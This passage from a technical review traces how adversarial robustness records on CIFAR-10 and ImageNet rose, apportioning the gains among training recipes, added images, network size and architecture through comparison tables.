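Adding the ordinary version of this module to the bottleneck block lowered robust accuracy by 0.55 points, although the module usually helps in standard training. With an extra connection that bypasses it, the same module raised robust accuracy by up to 0.98 points.

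The team combined the new block with the new proportions in four networks called RobustResNets. It trained these and ordinary WideResNets with the same recipe (TRADES, no added images, three runs each), roughly matching the computation per image. The table gives AutoAttack scores.

| Computation per image (billion operations) | WideResNet | Parameters (millions) | Robust (%) | RobustResNet | Parameters (millions) | Robust (%) | Gain (points) |
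|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 5 | WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 51.66 | A1 | 19.2 | 54.42 | 2.76 |
| about 10 | WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 51.97 | A2 | 39.0 | 55.49 | 3.52 |
| about 19 | WRN-46-14 | 128 | 52.63 | A3 | 75.9 | 55.84 | 3.21 |
| about 39 | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 52.80 | A4 | 147 | 56.29 | 3.49 |

The largest redesigned network has 147 million parameters and beats the 267-million-parameter WRN-70-16 by 3.49 points in robust accuracy. The smallest, with 19 million, beats it by 1.62. The redesigned networks also have higher clean accuracy in all four pairs. They have fewer parameters than the networks they are paired with but need about the same computation per image.

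Automatic architecture search had done less well. At about 5 billion operations, the searched networks RobNet, RACL and AdvRush scored 47.48%, 51.37% and 52.90%, so only AdvRush beat the plain WRN-28-10, which scored 51.66%. An earlier hand-made design, WRN-34-R, also reduced the last stage and scored 53.23%. That is 0.60 points above the WRN-46-14, which needs about the same computation, and 1.26 points above the similarly sized WRN-34-12, which needs half as much.

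The advantage of better designs shrinks when training improves. Under the best recipe without added images, the 147-million-parameter network scored 61.10% and the WRN-70-16 from Rebuffi and colleagues scored 60.07%, a lead of 1.03 points instead of 3.49. With extra real images, the leaderboard entry from Huang, Lu and colleagues scores 65.79%, slightly below the 66.58% of the WRN-70-16 from Rebuffi's team. The teams used different recipes, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the design.

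*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a cleaner test of the same pattern. It proposes similar rules for depth, width and block design and applies them to WideResNets. With one million images generated by the EDM diffusion model, it reports robust accuracy gains of one to three points over the unmodified networks, and its largest network reached 66.33%. With 50 million images, the redesigned WRN-70-16 scored 71.07%, against 70.69% for the ordinary one that Wang and colleagues trained. The 0.38-point gain set a record in 2023, but two runs of the same recipe could easily differ by that much. Clean accuracy was practically the same, 93.27% against 93.25%.

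### Vision transformers

In each layer of a vision transformer, every image patch can draw information from all the others, whereas a convolutional network processes one small neighbourhood at a time. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images and usually need more data, which long kept them behind convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists transformers from a 2022 paper, trained with extra real images, at 56.14% to 57.58% robust accuracy. The best WideResNet trained with such images scored about nine points higher.

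Juntao Wu and colleagues closed the gap by training a standard transformer on the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. In a shorter test run with only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, their mid-sized transformer reached 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 77.16% on clean images. When 90% of the training images were generated, it reached 73.77% under PGD and 94.40% on clean images.

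The table compares their networks with the best WideResNets trained on the same generated images. The "/2" in the names means the patches are two by two pixels, and B and L stand for "base" and "large".

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang) | 267 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Redesigned WRN-70-16 (Peng and colleagues) | 267 | 2,000 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
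| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

After 2,000 epochs of training, the smaller transformer leads the ordinary WRN-70-16 by 0.62 points in robust accuracy, with a third of the parameters and 56% of the computation per image. Some of that lead comes from tuning. Juntao Wu and colleagues set aside no validation images, so they apparently compared settings on the test set. With the TRADES weight and label smoothing that Wang and colleagues used, the transformer scored 71.07%, a lead of 0.38 points. The safer conclusion is that the small transformer matches the WideResNet on robust accuracy and beats it on clean accuracy.

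They also changed the optimiser from SGD to the newer Lion, which could have accounted for the result. To check, they trained a WRN-28-10 with Lion and got 67.42%, against 67.31% with SGD. The transformer does need Lion, since it reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with SGD.

Most of the improvement to 74.97% came from longer training. Going from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs added 2.80 points to the large transformer, while the small WRN-28-10 had almost stopped improving by 1,600. No large WideResNet was trained for 10,000 epochs on the same images, so a WideResNet might also have gained some of those 2.80 points. The closest comparison is the 2024 record holder from Bartoldson and colleagues, a WideResNet that also processed about 500 million images in training. The transformer beats it despite training on fewer distinct images of slightly lower quality.

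At the speeds reported in the paper, training the smaller transformer for 2,000 epochs takes about 2.6 hours on a large set of Google's TPU v4 processors, and training the larger one for 10,000 epochs takes about 43 hours on the same hardware. Juntao Wu and colleagues acknowledge that needing this much computation may put the work out of reach of groups with fewer resources.

To explain why transformers win, the paper uses heat maps in which the transformer's attention covers a whole object while the WideResNet's concentrates on its centre. It concludes that the WideResNet relies on memorised parts of the image, but a few heat maps are not enough to establish that. The CIFAR-100 results are better evidence of a real advantage. The large transformer reached 44.07% robust accuracy, against 42.67% for the WRN-70-16, and 82.45% clean accuracy, against 75.22%, though it had trained for three times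 as many epochs.

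## Dividing the CIFAR-10 gain among its causes

Better settings, new losses, extra images and larger networks each raised robust accuracy in separate experiments. Those gains can't be added up, because the experiments started from different networks and some of the techniques fix the same problem. One way to divide the 29.67-point gain is to order published networks by robust accuracy, from 44.04% to 73.71%, and credit each rise to whatever changed between one network and the next.

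The chain below uses no real images from outside CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists six of its eight scores. The other two are 52.19%, from Pang and colleagues, and 60.07%, from Rebuffi and colleagues. Stronger attacks have no row because they only lowered scores.

| Change | Scores (%) | Gain (points) | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better settings, same loss and network type | 44.04 to 52.19 | 8.15 | Different research groups; only weight decay (3.47 points) has a matched test |
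| Larger network, TRADES, SiLU and weight averaging | 52.19 to 57.20 | 5.01 | Different groups, four changes at once, larger batches and longer training |
| CutMix augmentation | 57.20 to 60.07 | 2.87 | Nearly matched; twice as many epochs |
| One million generated images | 60.07 to 64.25 | 4.18 | Same network; twice the epochs and batch size |
| 100 million generated images | 64.25 to 66.11 | 1.86 | CutMix dropped; 2.5 times the epochs |
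| Better diffusion model | 66.11 to 70.69 | 4.58 | Same network, epochs and batch size; half as many images, new labelling method, label smoothing |
| More and better images, larger network, more computation | 70.69 to 73.71 | 3.02 | Everything changed together |

The rises add up to 29.67 by construction, so the total is no evidence that the labels on the rows are right.

### Checking the rows

The split between the first two rows depends on the 52.19% that ends the first and starts the second. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with the same loss and weight decay and got 51.18%. With that figure instead, settings account for 7.14 points and the next row for 6.02. Random variation could explain part of the 1.01-point difference between the two results. So could the choice of checkpoint, because Gowal and colleagues chose theirs using held-out images, while Pang and colleagues probably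 used the test set.

The experiments of Gowal and colleagues also show that network size contributed about two points of the gain in the second row and the other changes about four. With the plain loss, widening the WRN-34-10 to a WRN-34-20 added 1.73 points. Training the WRN-34-20 with TRADES, SiLU, weight averaging and larger batches added another 3.91, and moving to the WRN-70-16 added 0.32.

The reverse order gives the same answer. Using the new recipe, Rebuffi and colleagues got 55.13% from a WRN-34-10 and 57.17% from a WRN-70-16, a gain of 2.04 points. But the agreement is a little lucky. Their WRN-34-20 scored 55.69% with nearly the same recipe that gave Gowal and colleagues 56.82%, so a split like this is probably accurate to about one point.

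Gowal and colleagues' separate tests on a WRN-28-10 are the closest thing to a published attribution for this row. TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU together add 3.12 points, switching to a WRN-46-20 (about as many parameters as the WRN-70-16) adds 2.44, and raising the batch size from 128 to 512 adds 0.88. These gains sum to 6.44 points, and the WRN-70-16 that combined the changes gained 6.34, so here the separate gains nearly add up to the total. The close match is also partly luck, because batch sizes of 256 and 1,024 gave no gain and the 0.88 may be mostly noise.

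The CutMix row is the cleanest in the chain because its gain barely changes in a matched comparison, at 2.90 points instead of 2.87. The gain was smaller on a ResNet-18, where CutMix added 1.76 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 2.55 points.

For the first million generated images, the two scores come from slightly different attacks. Under the same strong suite, the gain is 4.13 points.

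The row for 100 million images understates their effect because the 64.25% network used CutMix and the recipe in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* does not. Without CutMix, robust accuracy under the same suite rose from 63.58% with a million images to 66.10% with 100 million, a gain of 2.52 points. Part of that gain comes from longer training, but how much can't be determined from the published networks.

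The comparison behind the better diffusion model's gain is fairer than its caveats suggest. Both networks are WRN-70-16s that trained for 2,000 epochs with a batch size of 1,024, and the newer one had fewer distinct images. But the better generator's advantage depends on scale. With a million images, Wang and colleagues got 65.54% from the same architecture, 1.96 points above the 63.58% for the older generator. They also list a 2022 network from a different paper that scored 63.74% with a million of the older images and the same batch size and number of epochs, which makes the gain 1.80. So the better generator adds about two points with a million images and over four with 50 million and long training.

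### Splitting the last three points

The last row has no matched part, but Bartoldson and colleagues report a result that helps divide its 3.02-point gain. With the same training computation as the 2023 network of Wang and colleagues, they gained about one point using a network about a third of its size. This result appears to be the leaderboard's WRN-82-8, at 71.59%. About 0.9 points of the gain therefore came from using the same computation better, and the other 2.1 came with more computation.

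Most of that compute went into training on more images. The 2023 network processed 100 million images in training, counting repeats. The 2024 record holder processed 500 million but had only about a third more parameters. In other comparisons of network size, each doubling of parameters added between 0.4 and 1.2 points. At those rates, the extra parameters explain at most about half a point, though this is an extrapolation.

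Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a formula that divides the loss under attack, instead of the accuracy, among causes. It can be written as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\varepsilon}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the training runs. The first term is the loss due to the network being too small, the second is due to having too few images, and the third remains however large both become. Network size and image count sit in separate terms, so the formula supports giving each its own share. Image quality enters both of the other terms, so its value depends on how many images there are.

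The same study estimates that, with one of the best generators, a tenfold increase in computation should go into a network about 3.6 times as large and about 2.7 times as many images. The step to 73.71% put a much larger share of the added computation into images, which makes sense if the 2023 network was too large for the amount of training it got.

### Why the shares depend on the order

CutMix and generated images illustrate this best, because Rebuffi and colleagues trained each of two networks with neither, with only CutMix, with only generated images, and with both. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

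| Network | Neither | CutMix | One million generated images | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44 | 57.50 | 60.73 | 60.73 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14 | 60.07 | 63.58 | 64.20 |

On the WRN-70-16, CutMix adds 2.93 points if it is added first and 0.62 if it is added after the images. The images add 6.44 points if they are added first and 4.13 after CutMix. Either order ends at 64.20%. The separate gains sum to 9.37 points, but the network with both gained only 7.06. The 2.31-point difference is robustness that either technique could have supplied, presumably by reducing robust overfitting. On the WRN-28-10, CutMix adds no gain on top of the images.

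Averaging over all the orders is a common way to avoid favouring one, and the result is the Shapley value from game theory. On the larger network, this gives 5.29 points to the images and 1.78 to CutMix. The split is a reasonable convention, but the experiments determine only the four scores, not how to divide the gain.

Other techniques reinforce each other. CutMix helps only when combined with weight averaging, so on a WRN-28-10, averaging adds 0.78 points if it comes before CutMix and about 5.0 if it comes after. In the chain, averaging comes first, so most of the gain counts toward CutMix, even though it requires both techniques.

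The gains from small settings also overlap. On the WRN-34-10 of Pang and colleagues, label smoothing added 0.81 points and the Softplus activation function added 0.51, but together they added 0.72. These differences are close to the noise between runs, though Pang and colleagues also concluded that the gain from combining their tricks is not simply the sum of the separate gains.

A bigger problem with the CutMix row is that the record network apparently doesn't use CutMix. Wang and colleagues left it out, and the training settings that Bartoldson and colleagues took over from them don't include it either. The 2.87 points are correct as history, because CutMix did raise the best score without added images. But to explain what makes the 73.71% network robust, those points should be credited to the generated images that replaced CutMix, which then contribute 13.49 points between 57.20% and 70.69%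 instead of 10.62.

Early stopping hardly matters with plenty of generated images, so part of the 8.15 points for better settings may also overlap with the gain from added images. The size of this overlap is unknown because neither chain contains a network that combines the 2017 settings with added images.

### A second route, through real photographs

Another chain of comparisons adds the same causes in a different order, with real photographs early. Gowal and colleagues trained all the networks in the part of the chain from 50.80% to 65.88% robust accuracy, so differences between research groups do not affect those steps.

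| Change | Scores (%) | Gain (points) | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better settings | 44.04 to 50.80 | 6.76 | Different groups; slightly smaller network |
| 500,000 real photographs | 50.80 to 58.41 | 7.61 | Longer training and larger batches |
| TRADES | 58.41 to 59.45 | 1.04 | Matched |
| SiLU, weight averaging and better use of the photographs | 59.45 to 62.80 | 3.35 | Several changes at once |
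| Larger network (WRN-70-16) | 62.80 to 65.88 | 3.08 | Close to matched |
| CutMix | 65.88 to 66.58 | 0.70 | Close to matched |
| 50 million generated images replace the photographs | 66.58 to 70.69 | 4.11 | CutMix dropped; longer training |
| More and better images, larger network, more computation | 70.69 to 73.71 | 3.02 | Everything changed together |

CutMix adds 0.70 points here instead of 2.87 because it is added after the photographs. The larger network is listed in a separate row, at about three points.

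The evidence suggests that extra images mostly don't help large networks much more than small ones, which makes it easier to give size and images separate shares of the gain. Across the twelve network sizes that Gowal and colleagues trained, the photographs added between 7.34 and 8.49 points, with 7.61 for the smallest and 7.90 for the largest. Much of that spread could be noise.

Results from later recipes are similar. With padding and cropping, Rebuffi and colleagues gained 8.61 points from the photographs on a WRN-28-10 and 8.71 on a WRN-70-16. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, 100 million generated images added 7.86 points to a ResNet-18, 8.94 to a WRN-28-10 and 8.96 to a WRN-70-16.

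The photographs added nearly the same number of points to both network sizes in most of these comparisons. The largest difference, about two points, came with CutMix, where the photographs added 4.56 points to the smaller network and 6.49 to the larger. The smaller network has too little capacity to benefit from both CutMix and the photographs, and its score with photographs fell by 0.99 points when CutMix was added.

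Huang, Lu and colleagues gained only 1.14 points by moving from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 without added images. Under the recipe of Rebuffi and colleagues, the same change gained 2.73 points without added images and 2.83 with photographs. The training recipe therefore seems to explain the small gain better than the lack of images does.

### A range for each cause

The table lists the lowest and highest gains for each cause. A comparison is confounded if anything besides that cause changed that could affect the score.

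| Cause | Gain (points) | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better settings for plain PGD training | 3.5 to 8.2 | The low end is weight decay alone, a matched test; the rest is confounded |
| TRADES instead of the plain loss | 1.0 to 2.2 | Matched |
| Weight averaging | 0.7 to 1.4, about 5 with CutMix | Matched |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 0.6 to 1.1 | Matched |
| CutMix, with weight averaging | −1.0 to 3.1 | Matched |
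| First 500,000 to one million added images | 3.2 to 8.7 | Nearly matched; training length often differs |
| From one million older generated images to 50 million better ones | 6.4 to 7.1 | Confounded with longer training |
| WRN-70-16 instead of WRN-28-10 | 1.1 to 4.5 | Close to matched within each recipe |

The low ends and high ends cannot be summed because they come from incompatible orders. The broad groups are more stable. The next table divides the full 29.67 points in three ways. "Recipe" covers settings, loss, averaging, activation function and augmentation. In the first two columns, network size is credited with the 2.04 points measured between the WRN-34-10 and the WRN-70-16.

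| Group | Generated-image chain | Same chain, CutMix's gain credited to images | Real-photograph chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 14.0 | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| Added images | 10.6 | 13.5 | 11.7 |
| Larger network | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Last step, undivided | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The recipe figure in the last column includes a better mixing ratio and probably a rebuilt set of photographs. Together these added about 1.7 points in separate tests, and they could equally count as gains from images. If they are counted that way, recipe changes account for roughly 10 to 14 of the 29.67 points and added images for 11 to 13. Most of the undivided step probably comes from the images and the longer training they allow, which would make them the largest single cause in most of these accounts. Network size comes third in all of them, at two to four points.

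## The rise on ImageNet

The record on ImageNet has risen about as far as the one on CIFAR-10. In the table that Croce and colleagues distributed with their software in May 2026, the best robust accuracy rises from 29.22% for a 2019 network to 59.68%, a gain of 30.46 points. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Zeyu Wang, Xianhang Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0%, a result that is not in the table. Extra images, which helped so much on CIFAR-10, played almost no part until that result. The earlier gains came from newer architectures, better training recipes and larger networks.

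### How the task differs

ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 classes, compared with ten for CIFAR-10. The training set has about 1.28 million photographs, about 26 times as many as CIFAR-10's. Networks usually receive them at 224 by 224 pixels, so each image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The usual perturbation radius is 4/255, half that used for CIFAR-10, so the attacker can change each value by less but has far more values to change.

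Adversarial training takes much more computation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A 300-epoch ImageNet run processes 384 million images, while the 110-epoch CIFAR-10 recipe of Pang and colleagues processes 5.5 million much smaller ones. To save computation, most ImageNet teams use one to three attack steps in training instead of ten, which reduces robustness surprisingly little. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained a small network that reached 46.4% robust accuracy with one step and 47.5% with two. A third step added 0.7 points to their best small network and 0.14 to their best large one.

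RobustBench runs AutoAttack on a fixed set of 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A different random 5,000 would typically shift a score near 60% by about 0.7 points. Comparisons between networks are more reliable than individual scores, because all the networks are tested on the same images.

Scores on other image samples are not comparable with RobustBench scores. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 networks on 1,000 random validation images. At least seven of them are also in the RobustBench table, and all seven scored 1.0 to 2.7 points higher on the smaller sample. The best of the seven scored 62.3% on those 1,000 images and 59.56% on the leaderboard's images.

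### The records

The oldest record in the table belongs to a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, from a software library by Engstrom and colleagues. Salman and colleagues followed with a version twice as wide, and Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal followed with XCiT, a type of transformer. Liu and colleagues then trained a Swin transformer. Xu and colleagues later trained the same architecture with MIMIR, a method based on masked image modelling, in which a network learns by filling in hidden parts of images. All scores below come from AutoAttack on the leaderboard's 5,000 images.

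| Date | Network | Team | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | In the RobustBench table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | ResNet-50 | Engstrom | 62.56 | 29.22 | yes |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | Salman | 68.46 | 38.14 | yes |
| September 2022 | XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti | 73.76 | 47.60 | yes |
| February 2023 | Swin-L | Liu | 78.92 | 59.56 | yes |
| December 2023 | Swin-L | Xu | 78.62 | 59.68 | yes |
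| 2024 | ViT-g/14 | Zeyu Wang | 83.9 | 71.0 | no |

Most of the gain from 2019 to 2020 did not come from a larger network. Salman and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 scores 34.96%, 5.74 points above the 2019 network of the same type, and widening it added another 3.18 points. The later step from 47.60% to 59.56% is smaller than it looks, because in between Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal had reported 53.50% for a vision transformer that they did not release.

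The December 2023 record beats the previous one by 0.12 points, or six images. In 2024 Amini and colleagues reported that their MeanSparse operator raised Liu and colleagues' Swin-L to 59.64%, but the RobustBench table now lists the modified network at 58.92%, below the original. The same happened to MeanSparse on CIFAR-10.

### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt and Swin

Most of the entries near the top use one of three newer designs. XCiT is a transformer that borrows parts from convolutional networks. Swin is a transformer that works within small windows of the image and lowers the resolution in stages, as convolutional networks do. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network rebuilt with design ideas from transformers.

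Debenedetti and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, which Singh and colleagues list beside their own results. With the same training recipe (110 epochs, one attack step) and networks of 22 to 29 million parameters, a plain vision transformer scored 37.88%, XCiT 41.78% and ConvNeXt 44.40%. A ResNet-50 that another group trained for 100 epochs with one step scored 35.54%. A better architecture thus raised robust accuracy by up to about nine points at a similar size and amount of computation. RobArch-S, a residual network redesigned through a study of architectural choices, nearly matched ConvNeXt at 44.12%, but with three attack steps and about 40% more computation per image.

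A good architecture did not guarantee a good score. Three teams trained a Swin-B, the medium-sized Swin. A 2022 version scores 38.30% in Croce and colleagues' table, no better than a WideResNet from 2020. Singh and colleagues list a second version at 48.10%, and Liu and colleagues got 56.16%. The best of these scored almost 18 points higher than the worst, twice the gap between the architectures above.

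The choice between a transformer and a convolutional network matters much less. Under Liu and colleagues' recipe, Swin-B leads ConvNeXt-B by 0.34 points and Swin-L leads ConvNeXt-L by 1.08. The gap between ResNets and the newer designs is much larger in the same study, but those networks were also trained differently. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Liu and colleagues trained their ResNet-101 on a shorter schedule with SGD, and their Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation.

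### Ordinary pre-training, heavier augmentation and longer runs

Singh and colleagues measured what the recipe contributes by adding one change at a time. They started with 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights, with random cropping as the only augmentation. Then they made three changes:

1. They started from a network that had already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, without attacks. This adds no images, because the network learned from the same 1.28 million.
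2. They added heavy augmentation: CutMix, MixUp, random distortions (RandAugment) and blanked-out patches, along with label smoothing and weight averaging.
3. They trained for 300 epochs instead of 50.

They ran the whole sequence with two kinds of stem (the first layers of a network). The standard "patch stem" cuts the image into non-overlapping squares and converts each one separately. A "convolutional stem" shrinks the image gradually with several small, overlapping convolutions. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

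| Network | Starting recipe (%) | With ordinary pre-training (%) | With heavy augmentation (%) | With 300 epochs (%) | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 48.6 | 11.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 11.9 |
| ViT-S | 31.8 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 44.0 | 12.2 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 13.7 |

With the starting recipe, ConvNeXt-T reaches 37.1%, only about two points ahead of the best ResNet-50s. Pre-training helps both ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S, but it helps ViT-S more because vision transformers are harder to train from scratch. Heavy augmentation immediately adds about five points to ConvNeXt-T but adds nothing to ViT-S until training is longer. The gain credited to each step therefore depends on the order of the steps, as it did on CIFAR-10. For ViT-S, the 4.8 points gained in the last step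 probably come from augmentation and longer training together.

Pre-training also made the augmentation possible. Other groups had found that heavy augmentation made adversarial training collapse on ImageNet, and Singh and colleagues also failed when they trained a ConvNeXt this way from random weights. Starting from a normally trained network solved the problem, even for small networks and short runs.

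The benefit of pre-training to the final score is less clear when training is long. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B from scratch for 300 epochs with three attack steps and got 55.82%. With pre-training and a convolutional stem, Singh and colleagues got 56.28% after 250 epochs. Pre-training seems mainly to help the network reach a similar score sooner.

Results with larger pre-training sets were similar. Singh and colleagues found no additional benefit from starting with weights pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images and includes ordinary ImageNet. Liu and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet-21K made a Swin-B competitive after 100 epochs but barely changed its final score (57.4% against 57.3%, on their 1,000 images). Starting from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, lowered a ViT-B's score from 49.7% to 42.8%. They think this happened because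 the network had to rebuild its features during adversarial training.

The convolutional stem mainly helps transformers. It adds about four points to the fully trained ViT-S and 2.56 to the larger ViT-B, but only 0.9 to ConvNeXt-T and 0.04 to ConvNeXt-B.

Larger models raised robust accuracy further. With three attack steps, the small ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem reached 50.16%, and the one with three times as many parameters reached 56.28%.

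### The recipe behind the 2023 record

Liu and colleagues also tested the effects of the recipe's parts, using a Swin-S. Their scores come from the 1,000-image sample, so each image counts for 0.1 points and small differences mean little.

| Recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, 1,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extras | 73.9 | 48.7 |
| Plus RandAugment | 74.5 | 49.7 |
| Plus MixUp | 76.4 | 54.9 |
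| Plus label smoothing | 76.9 | 55.4 |
| Plus weight averaging | 76.6 | 55.6 |

MixUp contributes 5.2 of the 6.9 points and also raises clean accuracy. Weight averaging contributes 0.2 points, or two images, and Singh and colleagues also saw little or no effect from it. Liu and colleagues found that weight decay lowered robust accuracy from 55.4% to 54.7% at a setting of 0.01, 54.4% at 0.05 and 53.7% at 0.1. They suspect that strong augmentation and modern architectures already prevent overfitting, so weight decay only limits what the network can learn. Singh and colleagues found that raising or lowering weight decay from their own setting had no effect.

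The rest of the 2023 record came from a larger network. Swin-L has about 197 million parameters, compared with about 88 million for Swin-B, and its robust accuracy on the leaderboard's images is 3.40 points higher.

### Higher resolution at test time

ImageNet photographs vary in size, so a program resizes them before the network classifies them. Singh and colleagues trained networks at 224 by 224 pixels and tested them at other sizes. All eight networks they tested were more robust at 256 or 288 pixels, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. The robust accuracy of their ConvNeXt-B rose from 56.1% to 57.3%, and its clean accuracy from 75.9% to 76.9%. Larger images also make the attack stronger, because the attacker can change more values (31% more at 256 by 256 pixels) while the limit on the change to each value stays the same. At this radius, the gain from the extra detail evidently outweighs the stronger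 attack.

The benefit shrinks when the attacker can make larger perturbations. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the same network gains 0.6 points at 256 pixels and loses 2.5 at 320.

Zeyu Wang and colleagues list a ConvNeXt-L from Singh and colleagues at 57.7% robust accuracy when tested at 224 pixels and 59.4% at 320, the latter almost level with the 2023 Swin-L. The RobustBench table lists the lower figure. Part of the gap between entries in the table of records could therefore come from test resolution, which can be changed without extra training.

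### Training on a billion web images

Zeyu Wang and colleagues wanted to train much larger networks on far more images, but ordinary adversarial training would have required too much compute. They split training into two stages. The first, much longer stage uses small images, typically 112 by 112 pixels, and a weak attack of one or two steps. The second is brief and uses full-size images and three attack steps.

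They tested the design on a ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and measured its robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack. Training on full-size images throughout gave 54.5%. Shrinking the images in the first stage gave 52.5% with about a quarter of the computation. Hiding three quarters of the patches instead saved as much computation but gave at most 49.3%. Without the second stage, the network scored only 39.3%. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage took twice the computation and also gave 52.5%.

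Their largest sources of images were LAION-400M, with 400 million pictures from the web, and DataComp-1B, with about 1.3 billion. These pictures have captions but no class labels. The team therefore used the approach of CLIP, which pairs an image network with a text network and trains them to produce similar outputs for a picture and its own caption. The loss for a batch of n pairs is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,t_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,t_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\,v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right]$$

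Here v_i is the image network's output for picture i and t_i is the text network's output for its caption, both scaled to length one, and τ is a learned number. The first fraction is large when the caption matches its own picture better than the other pictures in the batch, and the second is large when the picture matches its own caption better than the other captions. The attacker alters the pictures to raise this loss, and the image network learns to keep it low. The text network is pretrained and stays frozen. Using a larger or smaller text network changed the result by at most 0.1 points.

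### What data, model and schedule each added

The team then increased the network size, the number of distinct images and the training length. Each row of the table builds on the one before. ViT-L and ViT-H are successively larger transformers, and scores again come from 20-step PGD.

| Network | Training images | Images processed in stage one | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) | What changed | Gain (points) |
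|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 73.0 | 52.5 | – | – |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 | model | 2.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | plus ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 | data | 1.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | plus ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 | schedule | 2.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | plus ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0 | 60.5 | model | 2.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | plus DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 | data and schedule | 7.7 |

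Larger models account for 4.4 of the 15.7 points, and data and schedule for the other 11.3. The gain from the last step can't be split between data and schedule, because the run on DataComp-1B had both a hundred times as many distinct images as ImageNet-21K and more than six times as much training. The second model step also changed more than the model, since the ViT-H trained on even smaller images and with one more attack step.

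The three factors depend on each other. Trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-H was only 0.2 points more robust than ViT-L, although it took more than three times the computation. With ImageNet-21K, its lead was 2.2 points. Longer training on ImageNet alone also gave diminishing returns. A larger network therefore needed more images to justify the extra computation, and using more images required longer training.

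The ranking of architectures also changed with scale. On ImageNet alone, a ConvNeXt-B beat the ViT-B by 54.2% to 52.5%, but with LAION-400M, the ViT-L beat a ConvNeXt-L by 62.2% to 58.5%. A Swin could not be trained this way because its windows were larger than what remained of the shrunken images in the last stage.

For the final networks, they added a short round of training at 336 by 336 pixels and evaluated the results with AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 images. The ViT-H reached 69.8% robust accuracy, and the ViT-g, with about a billion parameters, reached 71.0%. Both had 83.9% clean accuracy. The ViT-g took about 12 times the computation of Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. The team estimates that the same run without its two-stage shortcuts would have taken about 250 times as much.

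### Where the 71.0% stands in 2026

The 71.0% is not in the RobustBench table of May 2026, but it could still be on the full leaderboard, which Croce and colleagues note has a few more models than the table. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), which appeared months after the 71.0% was reported, still called the work of Liu and colleagues the state of the art on ImageNet. Most likely, nobody submitted the network to the leaderboard.

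The two newest ImageNet entries in the table are from September 2024, and both score below 54%. The diffusion-feature method of Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also helped on ImageNet, but the 71.0% from 2024 remains the highest published AutoAttack score at this radius. The older networks are still in use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, from November 2026, built its test images with four classifiers trained by Liu and colleagues.

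### The mix of causes, compared with CIFAR-10

The same techniques produce very different gains in robust accuracy on the two datasets. The table compares the gains from the experiments described so far. The ImageNet gains for added images were measured with PGD, and those for MixUp, weight averaging and weight decay were measured on 1,000 images.

| Change | CIFAR-10 (points) | ImageNet (points) |
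|---|---|---|
| About ten times as many real images | 7 to 9 | 1.4, or 3.6 with three times the training |
| Doubling the number of parameters | 0.4 to 1.2 | 2.3 to 3.7 for ConvNeXt and Swin |
| MixUp | 0.9 with weight averaging, negative without | 5.2 |
| Weight averaging | 0.7 to 1.4, about 5 with CutMix | 0.2 |
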